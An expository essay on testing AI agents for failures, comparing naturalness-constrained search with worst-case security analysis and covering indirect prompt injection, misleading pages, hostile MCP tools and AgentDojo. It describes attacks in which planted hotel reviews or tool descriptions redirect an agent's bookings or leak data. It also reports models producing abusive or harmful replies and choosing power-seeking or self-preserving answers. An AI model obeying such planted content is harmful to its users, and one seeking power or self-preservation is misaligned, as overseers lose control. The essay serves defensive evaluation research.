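# Attacker-controlled environments and the limits of naturalness constraints in testing AI agents

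## How agents are tested for failures and how attackers reach them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a multi-step task for a user, calling software tools and reading what they return. Agents book travel, answer email, move money and edit code, so a mistake can become an action before anyone has reviewed it. Developers therefore try to find an agent's failures before users do, and they now automate much of the search. A common rule in these searches is to keep only situations that could plausibly arise naturally. This saves effort and focuses testing on failures that users are likely to meet. It can also mislead developers, because outsiders write part of what many agents read, and an attacker chooses words for their effect on the agent, even if those words would be unlikely to occur by chance.

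### The agent loop

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026), a review of the field, defines an agent as a system that receives a goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results and revises its plan. The agent repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition ends the run. A person checks the work far less often than the agent acts. Within each round, most agents follow a pattern called ReAct. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes ReAct as a cycle of thought, action and observation, in which the model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the reply.

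A user asks a travel-booking agent: "Book me the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on 3 June, and a well-reviewed hotel near the conference for under £150 a night." The agent can query an airline data service, hold a seat and confirm a booking, much like the test agent in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025). It can also open hotel pages with guest reviews, read the conference invitation in the user's inbox, and use a price-comparison tool from an outside developer unknown to both the user and the agent's maker. In one run, the agent might search for flights, read the results, find the venue's address in the inbox, read six hotel pages, get total prices with taxes from the comparison tool, and then hold a seat and confirm the booking. Each reply is added to the text that the model reads at the next step.

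An agent's *environment* is everything it reads or acts on, except the instructions from its user and developer. A *channel* is a route by which content reaches the agent, such as the reviews, the inbox or the comparison tool's replies.

The separation between environment and instructions is clear in theory but much weaker inside the model. Hofer and colleagues explain that the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool reply into one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), with markers showing where each part begins. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. The same machinery processes a sentence from a hotel review and a sentence from the user, so the model has to infer from labels and context which to obey.

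### Failure search

Engineers were automating the search for failures in aircraft and self-driving cars before language-model agents existed. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the general scheme. It consists of a system under test, a simulated environment around it, and a safety property, for instance that two aircraft never come within a stated distance of each other. A piece of test software called the adversary chooses a series of disturbances, *x*. The simulation turns *x* into a history of events, *f(x)*, and any history that violates the property is a failure. Each *x* also has a probability, *p(x)*, based on expert knowledge or data, which models how likely those disturbances are in the real environment.

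Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks within this scheme. *Falsification* means searching for any *x* for which *f(x)* violates the property. *Most-likely failure analysis* means searching for the failure-causing *x* with the highest *p(x)*. *Failure probability estimation* means estimating how often a failure would occur if disturbances arrived at the rates given by *p*.

The scheme carries over to agents with little change. In a *failure search*, a program varies the environment (fares, hotel pages, emails, tool replies), runs the agent in each version, and keeps the runs where the agent does something harmful or wrong. When failures are rare, most randomly varied runs find none, so testers steer the search with a cost function, a number that drops as a run comes closer to failure. For aircraft, the number can be the closest distance between two planes. For the travel agent, it might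 be the number of steps left before the agent makes a booking the user never asked for.

Such tools are already in use. *STELLAR* (2026) compares guided search with random testing under an equal budget, on systems that include a BMW navigation assistant. *ProbeAgent* (2026) starts from failures that agents have already made, proposes an explanation for each, and builds new tests that change the task's context but keep the suspected cause, to see whether the same agent repeats its mistake. It collected 1,244 explained failures across 22 agent configurations and 10 benchmarks. It also warns that defects in the test environment can produce misleading results, so a count of agent failures may include faults in the simulation.

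An unrestricted search has a further weakness, because the definition of falsification does not include the probability *p(x)*. A hotel page can hold any string, and the strings that no hotel would publish vastly outnumber those that one might. A search that looks only for failures will therefore spend much of its time on unrealistic pages. It may return a flight that lands before it takes off, a room at minus £40 a night, or a review that repeats one syllable ten thousand times. The agent may well mishandle all of these, but a developer who fixes these failures is working on pages that no traveller will open, and counting them does not show how often real bookings will go wrong.

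Testers respond by making the search account for likelihood again. Corso and colleagues describe one method, which is to minimise *c(x) − λp(x)* instead of the cost *c(x)* alone. The tester sets the weight *λ*. The larger it is, the wider the margin by which an improbable disturbance must have a lower cost than a probable one to be selected. Another method penalises disturbances that break the rules of the domain, such as other drivers violating traffic law in a traffic simulation. For language models, the rule is often written in English. For example, the test generator in *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) must phrase every case as a plausible user message.

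A *naturalness constraint* is any rule that limits a search for failures to states that could plausibly arise when nobody is trying to cause a failure. Each such rule depends on a *reference distribution*, the probability distribution over environment states used to decide which states are likely. Testers sometimes write this distribution down as *p(x)*, but more often it is implicit in what a person or model treats as realistic.

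### Planted instructions, misleading pages and hostile tools

Attackers reach an agent through the channels from which it reads, and they have three main ways of doing so.

The best-known attack is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, so that it acts for someone other than its user. It is called indirect because the attacker never types anything into the agent. For example, a review on a page about a Lisbon hotel might tell AI assistants to book a different hotel or forward the user's itinerary to a stranger. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to applications that combine developers' instructions and third-party data in a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to keep them separate. As Syed and colleagues point out, reading pages and emails is the agent's job, so it cannot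 avoid the danger by declining to read them.

An attacker can also subvert an agent without giving it instructions. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes pages that do this with false, biased or incomplete information. For example, if a site sells plane tickets for £100 and falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days, an agent looking for the cheapest ticket will buy from it. A filter that looks for hidden commands might catch a site that tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, but it would find nothing in the refund offer. The rest of the page need not look suspicious either, since an attacker can do what the test pages in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) do, which is to keep the background facts true and falsify only the claim about the attacker's target.

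Schlichtkrull measured the effect on 19 models. In each of 60 fictional scenarios, a model received a document from a search and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. A language model drafted the scenarios, and Schlichtkrull edited them for plausibility. With no protection, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the misleading documents. When they also received a fact-check and a warning about the source, the range fell to between 0% and 31.7%. Those models date from 2025 and earlier, and passing on a document is a milder failure than paying someone. Still, the drop suggests that the models failed more from a lack of evidence about the claim than from an inability to use it.

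A *hostile tool* is a tool that the agent uses and the attacker controls. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs called MCP servers. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported over 16,000 public servers by August 2025, most of them from community developers, and found no robust auditing at the sites that host them. A *threat model* is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can write to, and what resources the attacker has. In this study's threat model, the attacker writes and publishes a server and controls its code and documentation, while the user, the application and the model are not malicious.

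An operator in that position can do more than the author of a review. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) explains that a tool's description enters the agent's prompt as soon as the user installs the tool, before the agent has called anything. The tool's replies come later, and its code may run on the user's own machine. The operator can also behave well at first and change the tool later, which *MCPThreatHive* (2026) calls a "rug pull". This is possible because MCP does not pin a tool's description to a fixed version, so a server may behave differently after passing an audit. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports a real case in which people who ran one server with automatic updates unknowingly began leaking the content of their email.

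### When an honest tool returns something false

An agent can receive the same false output from a tool whether or not the tool is at fault. Suppose the travel agent's comparison tool returns a fare of £100 when the true fare is £180. The tool may have read an old price from its cache, it may have correctly copied a false price that a ticket seller put on its own website, or its operator may have made the price up.

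The stale price is an *ordinary fault*, an error, outage or oddity that nobody designed to make the agent fail. Gupta lists stale data among such faults, alongside timeouts, rate limits, truncated or empty replies, and data formats that change without notice. These faults can do harm without an attacker. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Agents mostly admitted failure after a flat refusal, such as a denied permission, but when they received partial data they invented answers at rates of up to 38%. The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model.

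The seller's false price is hostile content that a non-malicious tool relays. *MCPThreatHive* describes a similar case from 2025, in which the hostile content was planted instructions rather than a false price. Crafted text in a code repository reached agents through a tool for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and gave attackers a way to reach private data even though the tool worked as designed.

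The distinction matters because these problems differ in how much information they affect and in how an agent can respond. A stale price can be too high or too low, and a second query may correct it. A dishonest seller skews information in its own favour but can falsify only its own listings, so the agent can compare them with other sellers'. A hostile operator can falsify every listing at once, rewrite the tool's description, and return true prices whenever it suspects a test, so querying the same tool again is useless.

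### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on planted instructions comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications that agents operate through tools. Its four suites of tasks cover an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a bank, and a travel agency. Each suite contains *user tasks*, which are legitimate requests, and *injection tasks*, which are an attacker's goals. In the travel suite, one user task is to reserve the cheapest top-rated hotel in London for a given date, and one injection task is to get the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris.

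The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite, so the travel suite's 20 user tasks and 7 injection tasks yield 140 cases. The first version had 629 cases. Later studies use 949, and the breakdown in *SecOPD* (2026) shows that the whole increase came from the workspace suite, which grew from 240 to 560. For each case, the software inserts the attacker's text at a marked place in the data, such as the body of an email, and runs the agent. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the simulated world to see whether the agent has, for example, sent an email or made a reservation. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

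AgentDojo reports three scores:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without doing the attacker any favours.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

An agent that ignores all email would have a very low attack success rate but be useless, so attack success and usefulness should be reported together.

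In 2024, AgentDojo's standard attack, a note that poses as a message from the user and asks for another job to be done first, worked on GPT-4o in roughly half of cases. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a success rate below 10% against the more recent DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence added. That decline is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the standard attack is a fixed text. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) cut its success rate on GPT-4o to zero just by having a language model clean each tool reply before the agent saw it, and concluded that the benchmark needed stronger attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues had foreseen the problem and designed AgentDojo to accept *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker revises in response to the particular agent or defence.

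Where the injected text enters also matters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and put an identical injection either in a tool's reply or in its description. Gemini-3-Flash followed the injection 8.8% of the time in the reply and 74.6% of the time in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% in the reply and 6.8% in the description. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order in the safety ranking depending on where the injection was placed. For most models, a test of replies alone would have missed little risk (the median was 1.4 percentage points), but it would have rated Gemini-3-Flash among the safer models.

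In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues put the attacker's text only in places where a third party could realistically write, but they do not require the text itself to be likely, as a naturalness constraint would. For example, an ordinary hotel listing would not contain a note, signed with the guest's own name, about a second reservation in Paris. A search with a naturalness constraint would discard that listing, even though anyone with an account on the booking site could publish it. The listing is very unlikely under any sensible reference distribution, but it is well inside the attacker's *feasible set*, which is all the content that an attacker under a given threat model could place before the agent, however unlikely it is by chance. Which environment states should count in a test when someone who wants the agent to fail can write part of the environment?

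## The case for searching only natural conditions

A naturalness constraint leaves attackers out of the search and counts only states that could arise without them. Its supporters argue that developers learn very little from an unlimited search about what will happen to honest users, and that those users' experience is worth measuring separately. This argument does not depend on attacks being rare or harmless.

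The case for searching only natural conditions rests on how easily an unrestricted search produces failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, causing a crash no system could avoid. A search that controls the oncoming car will find this crash whether the system being tested is good or bad, so finding it does not help anyone choose between systems. Roger (2025), in *An actually good realism constraint for honeypots using seeds*, makes a similar point about language models. He notes that people are very good at finding jailbreaks, prompts that make a model do what its developers trained it never to do, and calls such unrestricted searches "basically useless" for understanding a model's more natural failures.

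Failures in honest use can also be serious. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recalls a 2024 case in which Google's chatbot told someone discussing elder care, "You are a stain on the universe. Please die." A fixed test of a few thousand prompts would probably miss a failure this rare. To find it before users do, a developer needs a search that is far more efficient than waiting for the failure to occur, but that stays within the range of honest use.

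### The likeliest path to a collision

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing as a search of this kind and applied it to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. A simulator runs an encounter between two or three aircraft step by step. At each step *t* the simulation is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and a disturbance *x<sub>t</sub>*, such as a gust of wind, occurs with probability *p(x<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)*. The search is a most-likely failure analysis over the whole sequence of disturbances:

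maximise *p(x<sub>0</sub> | s<sub>0</sub>) × p(x<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(x<sub>T−1</sub> | s<sub>T−1</sub>)*, subject to the final state *s<sub>T</sub>* being a failure.

Here a failure is a near mid-air collision. One path to it might need a single event that happens once in 1,000 steps, while another needs three separate events that each happen once in 50, which gives a combined chance of 1 in 125,000. Other things being equal, the search ranks the single-event path higher.

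A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, chooses the disturbances. At each step before the run ends, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is more negative for less likely disturbances. The program receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in a collision. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so a near miss is penalized less than a wide one. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in a collision, the most likely one has the highest total reward. When the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, the program first learns to cause a collision and then learns to make that collision more probable.

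Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they had the search choose *seeds* instead of disturbances. A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same results, so a list of seeds is enough to replay any encounter exactly. Seeds picked at random produce disturbances at the rates that *p* specifies.

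An extension of the method compares two systems, such as ACAS X and its predecessor, by searching for the most likely path on which the new system fails and the old one does not. This excludes crashes that neither system could avoid, such as the one with the swerving car.

If the search finds the true maximum, no other path to failure is more likely under the model. If that most likely collision requires an absurd coincidence, every other collision is at least as improbable. In practice, the search algorithm is certain to reach the maximum only with unlimited runs, so a finite search gives engineers the most likely failure found so far.

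Even the full guarantee bounds only the probability of each failure path, not their total. Suppose the most likely collision has a probability of one in a billion per flight, and a million other collisions each have a probability of one in ten billion. Each is within the bound, but together they cause a collision about once in 10,000 flights. The number of paths is usually enormous. An encounter of ten steps with 100 possible disturbances at each step has 10<sup>20</sup> paths, so limiting the probability of each one barely limits the total. Adaptive stress testing therefore helps engineers decide which failure to fix first, but it cannot show that a system fails rarely enough to fly.

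### Limiting the number of seeds

Ranking failures by total probability works even less well for text than for aircraft. Honest owners could write a hotel page of hundreds of words in so many ways that any particular page is extremely improbable. The most probable page that causes a failure may be a short, bland one, and a developer would learn little from it about the others.

Roger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a constraint that avoids this difficulty. It applies to *honeypots*, test situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. He observes that testers who want natural honeypots currently rely on judgement about what is realistic, so they cannot compare search methods or settle arguments about cherry-picked examples. He then rejects the two obvious ways of making that judgement exact.

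Requiring inputs to look realistic is not enough to limit a search to natural conditions. Roger's example is an agent's history that contains many timestamps precise to the millisecond. He would not be shocked if some carefully chosen set of timestamps made a model behave badly, since researchers have found comparable weaknesses in image classifiers. If the travel agent has read ten tool replies, each with a timestamp, the millisecond digits alone allow 1,000<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, combinations. A search could find the one combination that causes a wrong booking, and every human or automated judge would pass it as ordinary, although no deployment would ever produce it.

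If testers instead required inputs to be likely, as measured by a language model that predicts user inputs, a threshold strict enough to exclude the log chosen to cause harm would exclude nearly every real log. A real log's timestamps are also only one of 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, so its probability is just as low.

The problem also arises without timestamps. Roger gave an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, several examples from AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests, and measured the probability the model assigned to another request from the collection. It was around 2<sup>−30</sup>, or one in a billion, even though the request fits the collection perfectly. If someone finds an AdvBench-style prompt on which a model misbehaves, they therefore can't tell from its probability whether it is an isolated case or one of many thousands of prompts that would cause the same failure. In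 a deployment with a million such prompts, an isolated case would almost certainly never appear, while the more common failure would appear often.

Both rules inspect a finished input, when what matters is how many alternatives the search could choose from. Roger's constraint limits that number directly. A developer trains a simulator, SIM, to imitate the input of benign users. SIM turns each seed into one complete input. If the developer expects *N* inputs in deployment, the search may use only the inputs that SIM produces from *N* seeds:

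{SIM(1), SIM(2), …, SIM(*N*)}.

Suppose a fraction *q* of all benign inputs would cause the failure. The chance that a deployment of *N* inputs contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the chance is the same for the *N* seeds. With a million inputs, this chance is about 63% if one input in a million causes the failure, and about 0.1% if one in a billion does. In the second case, a better search cannot raise the chance of success above 0.1%, because 99.9% of the time the seeds contain no failure to find. If the search does find a failure, that is therefore evidence that real users would probably have met something similar.

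On its own, the rule is correct but unhelpful. Consecutive seeds produce unrelated inputs, so the tester can't use one seed to choose the next and would have to run all million. Roger's solution is to use two seeds, each between 1 and √*N*, with one determining the first half of the input and the other the second half. For a million inputs, this gives 1,000 openings with 1,000 continuations each. A person or a language model can read the 1,000 openings, choose the five most promising and run the agent only on their continuations, which takes 5,000 runs instead of a million.

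Splitting makes it easy to miss a failure that depends on a rare opening, because the million combinations contain only 1,000 different openings. If the failure needs an opening that one benign user in a million would write, a real deployment has a 63% chance of including it, but the split search has only a 0.1% chance. The average number of failures across many repetitions is still correct, but the failures come in clumps, so a split search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than a search of a million independent seeds that finds none.

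In its general form, the proposal lets a tester change seeds at any point, so SIM writes some words with one seed and continues with another. Each switch lets the tester steer the text, and Roger sketches a way to convert all the seeds and switching points into a single number that measures how heavily the tester has selected. If SIM would write "non-refundable" once in 1,000 times, the tester must try about 1,000 seeds to get it. Two such choices use up a budget of a million. Timestamps left to chance use up nothing, while ten timestamps chosen to the millisecond would need a budget of 10<sup>30</sup>. The measure therefore allows the honest log and rules out the rigged one, which neither realism nor likelihood could do.

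Roger's document is a proposal and reports no experiments. He expects people to beat language models at this kind of search, and suggests a public contest to find the least heavily selected input that still causes bad behaviour. He also suspects that training a model on such inputs would improve its general behaviour more than training it on the strings that unrestricted attacks produce. The proposal depends on SIM, which he assumes captures the input distribution perfectly, though he calls this "somewhat unrealistic". The assumption is harder to meet for agents than for chatbots. A simulator for the travel agent would have to write fares, emails and tool replies as well as the user's messages, and each would have to respond to what the agent had just done. Roger acknowledges that a simulator for interactions over several turns is harder to train.

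He also deliberately excludes adversarial inputs. SIM imitates benign users, and he wants it to match natural deployment. If SIM's training data contained only honest hotel pages, a listing with a planted instruction would require an enormous budget.

### Searching for kinds of request

Another way to avoid freak inputs is to search for categories of input rather than individual inputs. Rahn and colleagues call this *abstractive red-teaming*, where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Each category is a plain description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles.", and covers many possible messages. If a model often misbehaves across the whole category, its failure cannot depend on one particular string, and a new user who sends that kind of message is likely to meet the same problem.

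The researchers collected 1.4 million messages from public datasets, mostly real conversations with chatbots, and kept only each user's opening message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described every message with ten short statements about its content, style and format. They used these to train two small language models, one that produces categories at the rates found in the data and one that writes realistic messages to fit a given category. A third model scores how badly a reply violates a principle, such as that the assistant should not encourage illegal behaviour. A category's score is the average over 16 messages and their replies.

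Two algorithms look for high-scoring categories. *Category-Level RL* uses reinforcement learning to retrain the model that produces categories, so that it proposes more categories that cause violations. It doesn't retrain the model that writes the messages, which keeps them natural. *Query-Category Iteration* works without retraining any model. It keeps a pool of the five messages that have drawn the worst replies so far and asks a strong language model which five attributes they share. It then writes new messages from subsets of those attributes, adds some from random categories, and updates the pool with the highest-scoring messages.

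The comparison method draws categories at random, at the rates found in the data. In a summary of the work, Rahn and colleagues liken it to "simulating a deployment", so an algorithm that beats it finds failures sooner than waiting for users would. Each method could send 102,400 messages to the model under test. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the best category that each method found had these average violation scores:

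| Violation | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocating AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Abusing the user | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| Supporting illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because each principle has its own scoring model. Both algorithms also beat random sampling in every other comparison. Category-Level RL usually reached the higher final score, while Query-Category Iteration found good categories with fewer messages. Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against twelve principles, but they compared the algorithms with random sampling on only four of those models, and covered all twelve principles only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three Claude models appear only in examples of what the searches found.

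The examples are the most persuasive part of the case for anyone worried about failures that honest users could trigger. When people asked GPT-4.1-Mini to list useful items for surviving in prison, it recommended improvised blades and lockpicks. Claude Sonnet 4, asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, often reminisced about its own childhood. A user could send either request without bad intentions, and few testers would think to try either.

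These examples came from searches with a filter that rejected messages asking too openly for bad behaviour. The scores in the table came from searches without the filter. In one unfiltered run, the best category for abuse was messages ordering GPT-4.1-Mini to be rude and aggressive, with obscenities in Spanish, and the model complied. The scores therefore show that the algorithms find violations efficiently in general, but not how efficiently they find the innocent requests for which the method is most useful.

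A category can also become so narrow that few users ever send a message that fits it. The unfiltered category for abuse had more than ten attributes. A shorter category covered requests in Russian for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku blamed migrants in about 29% of its replies to these requests, but the rate fell when Rahn and colleagues changed any one attribute, for instance by replacing Russian with Ukrainian or Paris with Rome. How many users will see the failure depends on both the violation rate inside the category and the share of traffic that fits it, which the study did not measure. If one message in a million fits, a billion messages would produce about 290 such replies.

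The method is also limited by its data, which are messages from people chatting with a model. The search varies only what the user says. To apply the method to the travel agent's environment, a developer would need a similar collection of hotel pages, emails and tool replies, and would have to decide whether to keep any written to deceive.

### Estimating how often a rare failure will happen

A developer deciding whether to release an agent also needs to know how often a failure will occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate that rate when it is far too low to measure by ordinary sampling. A test of 65,000 random inputs will almost certainly find no failures, whether the failure rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

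One solution is *importance sampling*. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, *q*, in which failures are more common, and multiplies each failure by *p(x)/q(x)* to correct for the change in that input's frequency. Suppose one hotel page in 10,000 says the hotel has closed for repairs, and the tester raises this to one page in two. In 1,000 test runs, the agent reads 500 such pages and wrongly books 100 of the hotels. Each wrong booking counts as (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/5,000, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 1/5,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 50,000. Random sampling would have needed about five million runs to record as many failures.

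Importance sampling still requires the tester to find some failures. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate how likely the failure is. They tested both methods on tiny language models of one, two and four layers, for outputs with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling.

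The experimental setup was very different from a working agent. The "failure" was the appearance of one particular token, and the inputs were strings of independent tokens. Wu and Hilton's definition of the problem also starts from a formally specified input distribution, which nobody has for the web pages and emails that an agent will read next year.

The research lab Transluce offers a floor in place of an estimate. It describes the method, the *propensity bound* or PRBO, in an entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Transluce trains reinforcement-learning agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour, and from these it calculates a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model shows that behaviour. A standard inequality shows how a search can yield a floor of this type. Let *g(x)* be the chance that prompt *x* brings out the behaviour, *p* the distribution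 of realistic prompts and *q* the distribution of prompts that the trained agent writes. Then

log E<sub>*p*</sub>[*g(x)*] ≥ E<sub>*q*</sub>[log *g(x)*] − KL(*q* ‖ *p*).

The left side is the logarithm of the true rate. The last term measures how far the agent's prompts have moved from realistic ones, and the further they have moved, the lower the floor. If the agent has learned to write one type of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 realistic prompts, and the model misbehaves on half of the prompts of that type, the floor is one in 20,000. Failures the agent never found can only raise the true rate above this floor.

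Rahn and colleagues object that searches like Transluce's optimise single prompts, so the behaviour may depend on exact wording that no user will repeat. The floor also applies to deployment only if real prompts follow *p*. A user who has learned which prompts work can send only those, and will then see the behaviour in half of all replies, however low the calculated floor.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast a model's behavior in a large deployment from a much smaller test that found no failures. They note that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. Their method uses the fact that a prompt that appears harmless may still cause a bad reply on a small fraction of tries. They call this fraction the prompt's *elicitation probability* and study how its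 highest value rises as the number of prompts grows.

Jones and colleagues found that the rise often follows a regular pattern. If *p<sub>n</sub>* is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −log(−log *p<sub>n</sub>*) rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They fit this line to only the ten highest values in the test. For example, suppose that −log *p<sub>n</sub>* is 16 for the worst prompt in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. It halves with each tenfold increase in *n*, so the forecast is 4 for the worst in 10,000 and 2 for the worst in 100,000. The worst prompt in 1,000 therefore causes a bad reply about once in 3,000 tries, and the worst in 100,000 is forecast to cause one about once in seven.

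To check the forecasts, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the value for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values was too low 72% of the time.

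Another experiment was closer to honest use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts like those a business might write to set up an assistant, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it acts.

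Jones and colleagues also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts gets a bad reply when each is answered once. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the elicitation probability of prompt *i*, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*). The aggregate risk includes the many small contributions that adaptive stress testing leaves out, and it can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. Forecasts from samples of 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20, averaged on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

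All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Developers can approximate this by sampling past traffic or running a small trial release, and Jones and colleagues hope that for many risks past prompts will resemble future ones. Their test on dangerous substances did include hostile users, but these users drew every prompt from one fixed source and never revised a prompt after seeing the model's reply. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Travellers will probably keep asking for flights and hotels much as they did last year, but a hotel owner who finds a sentence that misleads the booking agent can put it in every listing the next day, however rarely that sentence appeared in the test.

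## The case for dropping likelihood when an attacker writes the content

Computer-security researchers ignore likelihood when they analyze attackers like the dishonest hotel owner. For each channel an attacker can write to, they ask what the attacker could put there and what the system would do on reading it. They can still accept natural tests as a good measure of natural failures, but they doubt that the measurement holds once someone is choosing the content. A short piece of probability theory shows when it holds.

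### When a natural failure rate still holds

Let *P* be the natural distribution over environment states, *Q* the distribution that the agent actually meets after release, and *F* the set of states in which it fails. A natural test estimates *P(F)*, but users experience *Q(F)*. Suppose there is a number *c* such that no state is more than *c* times as common after release as it was in nature, so that *Q(x)* ≤ *cP(x)* for every *x*. Adding up this inequality over all the states in *F* gives

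*Q(F)* ≤ *cP(F)*.

A developer who has an upper limit on the natural failure rate can therefore multiply it by *c* to get a limit for the new conditions. Suppose the travel agent fails on at most one in a million of last year's hotel pages. During a large conference, pages with a "fully booked" notice become 20 times as common, and no other page increases by more than that. The agent then fails on at most one page in 50,000, whichever pages cause the failures.

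The smallest *c* that works is the largest value of *Q(x)/P(x)*, and an attacker can make this very large by publishing something that nobody else would write. Let *a* be the *attack share*, the fraction of the content an agent encounters that an attacker placed there. If the attacker always uses the same text *t*, then *c* must be at least *a/P(t)*. With an attack share of one in 10,000 and a text that occurs naturally once in a billion pages, *c* is at least 100,000, so a natural limit of one failure in a million pages becomes a limit of one in ten. If the text occurs naturally once in 10<sup>15</sup> pages, the limit is far above 100% and therefore useless to the developer. If nobody would write the text by chance, *P(t)* is zero and no value of *c* works.

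The true failure rate in these examples is far below one in ten. Only one page in 10,000 is hostile, so the attacker can add at most one in 10,000 to the natural failure rate. But setting this limit requires knowing how much of what the agent reads can come from the attacker, which a test on natural pages cannot measure.

### One sentence in ten million page reads

Suppose the travel agent reads ten million hotel pages a month, and a certain sentence appears by chance on one page in a billion. On average, the agent would read that sentence 0.01 times a month, or about once in eight years. If a hotel owner puts the sentence on a page that accounts for one in every 10,000 reads, the agent would read it 1,000 times a month. If the sentence causes a wrong booking half the time, that makes 500 wrong bookings a month.

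Adaptive stress testing would rank this failure far below likelier ones, and a search of ten million seeds under Roger's seed constraint would have about a 1% chance of containing it. Both methods would accurately reflect natural conditions. A better estimate of *P* would not help, because the one-in-a-billion figure was already accurate.

A developer might try to measure what attackers write and add it to the reference distribution. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains when this works for inputs designed to make a machine-learning model err. If the attacker's method doesn't depend on the model under attack, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker fits each input to the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to sample, because the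 inputs change when the model does. For example, after the developer retrains the agent to ignore the hotel owner's sentence, the owner looks for another one.

The alternative is to bound the worst result that the attacker can achieve. Let *A* be the feasible set and *g(n, x)* the chance that the agent fails when the attacker writes *x* and everything else is *n*. The quantity to keep low is

max<sub>*x* in *A*</sub> E<sub>*n* ~ *P*</sub>[*g(n, x)*].

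An attacker who alternates between texts cannot succeed more often, on average, than with the best one alone. A limit on the best text's success rate therefore holds for any text or mix of texts in the feasible set, including texts that nobody has thought of yet. Likelihood no longer applies to the part that the attacker writes, but it still applies to *n*, which covers the user's request, the honest pages and any ordinary faults.

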